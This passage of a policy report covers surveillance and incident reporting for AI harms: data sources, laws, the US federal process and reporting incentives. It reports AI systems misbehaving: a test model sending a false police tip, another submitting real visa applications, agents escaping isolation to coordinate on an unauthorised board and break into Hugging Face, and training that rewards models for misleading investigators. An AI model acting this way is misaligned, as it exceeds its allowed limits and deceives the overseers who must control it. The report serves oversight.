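| Cost per fraud prevented | £2,500 | £5,000 |

The hold prevents three times as many frauds as the password, although the password works twice as well for the people who use one and costs half as much per fraud prevented. Spending more on the password campaign might not close the gap if most families never agree on one. Doing both would prevent about 3,000 frauds if the two work independently (800, plus 24% of the remaining 9,200). The CDC's account of Haddon's work treats combining measures in this way as a guiding principle of injury control.

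The hold would also delay many honest payments, including house deposits and payments in real emergencies. The table leaves out these delays. If customers disliked the hold as much as drivers disliked the starter lock, politicians might abolish it within a year, and the cheaper, weaker measure would have been the better choice.

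## Building a surveillance system from several sources

The figures in that comparison of passwords and payment holds are invented because nobody collects real ones. Collecting them would require combining several sources, much as American road statistics combine police reports, death certificates and traffic counters. Public health agencies already have criteria for judging whether such a system works.

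### What makes a surveillance system good

In 1988 the CDC published guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems, and it updated them in 2001. The criteria include sensitivity, predictive value, representativeness, timeliness, acceptability and operating cost.

Sensitivity, also called ascertainment, is the share of real cases that a source records. Raising it usually lowers predictive value, the share of recorded cases that are real.

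Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 people in a year. A narrow search of medical notes picks out 500 people, of whom 400 were really harmed, so its sensitivity is 40% and its predictive value is 80%. A broader search picks out 2,400, of whom 800 were harmed. Sensitivity rises to 80%, but predictive value falls to 33%, so clinicians have to read three records to find one real case. Under the guidelines, low sensitivity is acceptable for tracking trends if it stays about the same, as it does when road deaths are counted only if they occur within 30 days of the crash.

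A surveillance system is representative if the cases it records resemble all cases in who was harmed, where and when. Timeliness is the delay between the harm and someone acting on it. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring companies to report within a day of discovery would have saved a week or two at most, because most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

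Acceptability means that people and organisations are willing to take part. Even a well-designed system can fail if the industry doesn't want it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes one success and one disappointment. Pilots and other aviation workers in the United States can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railway regulator copied the scheme and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those later left.

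### Six sources, none of them enough

The table compares six possible sources of data on AI harms. The entries are rough judgments, and some assume improvements that nobody has made yet, such as hospital staff asking about chatbots.

| Source | Sensitivity | Predictive value | Representativeness | Timeliness | Acceptability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory company reports | High for known harms above the threshold, zero below it | High | Only the companies covered | Days after discovery | Low, because companies fear lawsuits | Moderate |
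| Providers' usage data | Finds no cases | Not applicable | Each provider's own users | Days | Low, because of privacy and trade secrets | Low |
| Hospital sample | Good for injuries | Good | Good for people who seek care | Months | Fairly good | Moderate |
| Population survey | Good for fraud, zero for deaths | Low for rare harms | Good | About a year | Good | High |
| Insurance claims | Good for insured losses | High | Only people and firms with cover | Months | Moderate | Low |
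| News databases | Low and unknown | Moderate | Poor | Days to years | High | Low |

Each source has gaps that another can fill. Company reports can include details that no journalist or doctor could get, such as the model version, but a company may never learn that a user died. Hospital staff see the injury but not the chat log. Insurers check claims carefully because they pay them, and they know how many customers they cover, but few people have insurance against sexual deepfakes. The news is still the best place to notice types of harm that reporting forms don't yet include.

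A government complaints line would not fill these gaps by itself. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of people who had had problems with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a government agency. AI companies therefore probably receive many more complaints from users than regulators do, and a reporting law could require the companies to pass on the serious ones.

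In the United States, the aviation regulator records an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft by combining reports from several sources. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten other sources contribute.

For AI, the best combination depends on the harm:

| Harm | Cases | Exposure | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm after talking to a chatbot | Hospital sample and coroners | Providers' counts of people who discuss suicide | Medical records |
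| Voice-cloning fraud | Survey, checked against bank and insurance records | Census population, with attempts from the survey | Loss as a share of income, from the survey |
| Sexual deepfakes | Survey and platforms' removal records | Census population | Survey, with audience size from platforms |
| Biased automated decisions | Comparison of groups in employers' or lenders' records | Number of decisions | What each person lost |
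| AI agents that escape from tests | Mandatory company reports | Number or length of test runs | Investigation |

A hypothetical example for self-harm shows how the sources could be combined. Researchers estimate from a sample of hospitals that 3,000 people nationally were treated for self-harm in one year after discussing suicide with a chatbot. Chatbot providers report that 2 million people had such discussions that year, so the treatment rate is 1.5 per 1,000. A survey finds that another 6 million people had suicidal thoughts but did not tell a chatbot. The hospital sample implies that 12,000 of them were treated for self-harm, or 2 per 1,000.

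So the people who talked to chatbots seem to have fared slightly better. They may have been less ill to begin with, and the estimates are also uncertain. If the hospital figure could be wrong by 20% and the providers' figure by 30%, and the errors are independent, the margin for the first rate is roughly:

√(0.20² + 0.30²) = 36%

The rate could then be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.0 per 1,000, and the two groups might not differ. Providers also count accounts rather than people, so someone who confides in two chatbots appears twice. The survey could correct for this by asking people how many chatbots they use.

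### What the law requires

Lawmakers have focused almost entirely on company reports. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents, and New York's was not yet in force. Wei and Heim would also count China, which has required generative AI services to report illegal content since 2023, though illegal content is not the same as harm.

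| Rule | Who reports | Threshold | To whom, and when | Exposure reported? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | EU AI Office, without undue delay | No | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers, and in some cases deployers, of high-risk systems such as hiring software | A "serious incident" | National authorities, within 15 days, or sooner for deaths | No | Not required |
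| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Catastrophic harm, some injuries and deaths, or dangerous deception of the developer | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | No | Only an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers of such models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches or loss of control | A new state office, within 72 hours | No | Not required |
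| US federal process (since October 2026) | AI companies, with no statute behind the demand | "Rogue behavior", not yet defined in law | A system still under construction | Not so far | Voluntary |

The EU has the broadest threshold. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT could qualify under Article 55, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

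Article 73 is the only one of these rules aimed at systems that decide who gets a job or a loan, but it may produce few reports for some time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for some products. Reports under the two articles also go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is responsible for combining them.

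SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Fraud, sexual deepfakes and biased decisions will almost never reach that threshold. If a developer loses control of a model, or someone steals its weights (the numbers that make it work), the event counts only if a person is hurt or killed.

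The wording of a reporting threshold can make a difference. Wei and Heim cite research on American states that require companies to report data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, possibly because companies began to protect data better.

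### The federal process

The US process began after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The State Department processed none of the applications. After Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI) told companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

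*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build the reporting system. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies still have reasons to comply, as Michael has threatened to use export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

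The next day the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that include keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by their operator. A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

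This is a clearer case definition than most, but a narrow one. If a criminal tells a program to clone a voice, the program is following instructions, so the fraud is not a control incident. Biased hiring software is also excluded, because it does what its operator wants. The definition also leaves some doubt about what counts as one occurrence, because the visa applications could be counted as one, two or twenty. The agencies leave a severity scale for future work.

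On 12 November the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Their reports would be useful because the victims of an attack have less reason to play it down than the company whose model carried it out. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists information sharing, and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users, as future work.

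### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The incident is an especially good test for a reporting law because it was serious, it crossed company boundaries and its causes matter to every developer.

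California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI. This is presumably because the agents physically hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. New York's law was not yet in force, and the federal process did not exist.

OpenAI notified the EU, though it may not have been required to. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. GovAI criticizes EU law for requiring neither an independent investigation after a notification nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. However, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps within the month.

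Also, none of the laws requires a company to report how many tests it ran, so a rise in escapes could mean either that agents became riskier or just that companies ran more tests.

The break-in also led people to look harder for similar incidents. Developers soon found some at other firms that had not been discovered or disclosed before, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), which summarizes a policy memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. A chart of known escapes by date of discovery would therefore rise steeply in the second half of 2026, even if agents had escaped at a steady rate all year.

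### Where the design proposals disagree

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They describe any reporting system by seven choices:

1. its goal, either learning or holding someone accountable
2. who submits reports and who receives them
3. whether it covers safety, security or rights
4. whether it covers only actual harm, or also near misses and hazards
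5. whether reporting is compulsory
6. whether reporters can stay anonymous
7. what happens after a report

The purpose of a reporting system affects most other choices about its design. A regulator needs names and compulsory reports to punish negligence, but to learn about mistakes it needs people to admit them freely. Wei and Heim found that one system rarely does both, and suggest that separate systems may be necessary.

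GovAI's brief recommends compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses, including those that occur during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would look into the most serious ones, and developers would have to fix what went wrong. To keep reports candid, the brief suggests trialling safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports.

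One reason to include near misses is that they are more common than harm, which makes a change in risk easier to detect. One estimate for healthcare, cited by Wei and Heim, is that they happen up to 300 times as often. If a developer with one harmful escape and 300 near misses a year halved its risk, the fall to 150 near misses would be obvious, but nobody could detect the change from the escapes alone. This works only if near misses and harmful escapes have the same causes, which is not always true of minor and severe crashes.

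Making near-miss reports compulsory is more doubtful. Most industries keep them voluntary, and a company's own staff decide which risks are "reasonably foreseeable". Wei and Heim report that when NHTSA was vague about which safety documents it wanted, some car manufacturers denied that defects existed, and one later recalled cars for the problem it had disputed. A short list of specific events, such as an agent reaching the open internet from a sealed test, would be easier to enforce and to count.

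Matias and Zhang disagree with existing laws, and to some extent with GovAI, about who should report. Under New York's law, whether a developer is covered depends on how much money and computing power it uses for training. Matias and Zhang argue that the risk depends more on how autonomous a system is, where people use it and what tools it has. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models, running on local computers, could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a downloadable model can't see what people do with it, so Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain.

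The gap seems real, but more reporters would not entirely close it. A criminal who runs a downloaded model at home will not report misusing it. A surveillance system has to find such cases from the victims' side, through hospitals, banks and surveys, and there may be no usage data at all.

In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory, and is meant for any kind of AI system in any country. Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC had only six fields in common in 2024, so analysts could not easily combine the two databases. Shared fields would make combining them easier, but would not give anyone a reason to report incidents.

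There is also disagreement about who should receive the reports. Wei and Heim think a body without regulatory powers, like NASA in aviation, can win more trust. New York has made its new office, DIGIT, responsible for both monitoring incidents and enforcing the law. Staff at a Commerce Department centre for AI standards, one of the federal agencies behind the ten practices, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Companies may be less frank with a centre that seems to answer to politicians, and the public may be less likely to believe its figures.

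Independence matters most when the organisation that files a report might also be blamed. NHTSA regulates carmakers and also runs FARS, which records road deaths, but FARS analysts get their records from police and coroners, not from the carmakers.

Neither Wei and Heim's seven choices nor GovAI's seven recommendations include exposure data, which would be fairly simple to add. Every three months, each large provider could report its number of users, the number who discussed a few defined subjects such as suicide, and the hours its agents ran, broken down by country and age group. Without these figures, AI reporting would repeat the main flaw in NHTSA's crash reports for self-driving cars, which do not include miles driven.

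### Privacy and trade secrets

A system that tracks conversations about suicide could do harm. If people thought the government could read what they told a chatbot, some would stop confiding in it, including some who had nobody else to talk to. Hospital patients might also resent questions about their private chats.

Providers can supply exposure data as totals, so nobody outside the company needs to read users' conversations. To protect privacy further, a provider can add a random number to each total. If that number is typically about 20, it changes a total of one million by a negligible 0.002%, but it would make a count of 12 deaths useless. Case records therefore need a different kind of protection, such as a small team with a legal duty of secrecy that removes names before anyone else sees the data.

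Companies also say that usage figures are trade secrets, and a rival could learn a lot from a detailed breakdown. Publishing only a combined total would not always keep them secret, because in a market with two companies, each could subtract its own figure to get the other's. Rounding the figures and delaying them by six months would remove most of their commercial value while barely affecting a yearly rate. The largest companies already announce their user numbers when it benefits them.

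Secrecy is easier to justify for security flaws, because a public report that explains how agents got out of a test might help someone repeat the attack. It makes sense to share such details only with other developers and the government at first.

### Cost and duplication

The public side of the system would be fairly cheap. If each interview cost $50, a yearly survey of 19,000 people would cost $950,000. Hospitals that already report injuries could add a question about chatbots, which would take staff time but wouldn't require a new network.

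The burden on companies is a more serious objection, because reporting rules tend to multiply. By 2023, 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. Representatives of three critical industries told government auditors that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder (Geller, 2026, *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*). An AI company that operates in Europe, California and New York will soon have to work with at least three definitions of an incident and three reporting deadlines.

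One remedy is to have a single place to report incidents. The US Coast Guard runs a centre that takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the right agency. Another is to collect only information that someone will use. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues for tying reporting rules to stated policy purposes. For surveillance, this would mean a short form for every case and a long one for the few that investigators examine.

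Matias and Zhang's broader approach would cost more because it would include small firms that build products on other companies' models. A threshold based on the number of people affected would exempt most of these firms. Unlike a threshold based on computing power, it would also reflect changes in exposure.

### The incentive to look less

A company that searches hard for failures will find more of them. Suppose company A has 200 incidents a year and detects 90%, while company B has 400 and detects 30%. A reports 180 and B reports 120, so B looks safer although it has twice as many incidents. If the public or the courts punish companies for the incidents they report, A will be tempted to search less hard.

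Fear of lawsuits makes this worse. Hoefer points out that a candid report on what failed, and when engineers knew about it, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms may deliberately keep fewer records for this reason. The fear is reasonable, since California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in even though the state's reporting law had not required a report.

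Legal protection can encourage reporting. In one survey of healthcare staff, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in court. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the White House task force has recommended at least 12 months of leniency for companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It describes the proposal as intended for companies hit by AI-driven attacks.

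*Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy group EPIC, objects to a Senate proposal that would limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them. A law could reconcile this objection with the safe harbour by barring the use of a report as evidence while leaving victims free to sue over the harm itself, using logs and witnesses. Companies could then report candidly and still be liable for negligence. This depends on the logs surviving, so GovAI's recommendation that the law specify which data developers must keep seems at least as important as the safe harbour.

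Protection for reporters would not fix the comparison between A and B, which requires a measure of how hard each company looks. One option is for an outside auditor to plant 100 realistic test incidents at each company and see how many its staff catch. If they catch 90 at A and 30 at B, the auditor can correct both counts:

A: 180 ÷ 0.90 = 200

B: 120 ÷ 0.30 = 400

The correction depends on how closely the test incidents resemble real ones, and staff may catch planted cases more easily. AI agents add a difficulty that crash investigators don't have. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable way yet to prevent this. An auditor should therefore rely on records the agent could not have altered rather than on the agent's own account of what it did.
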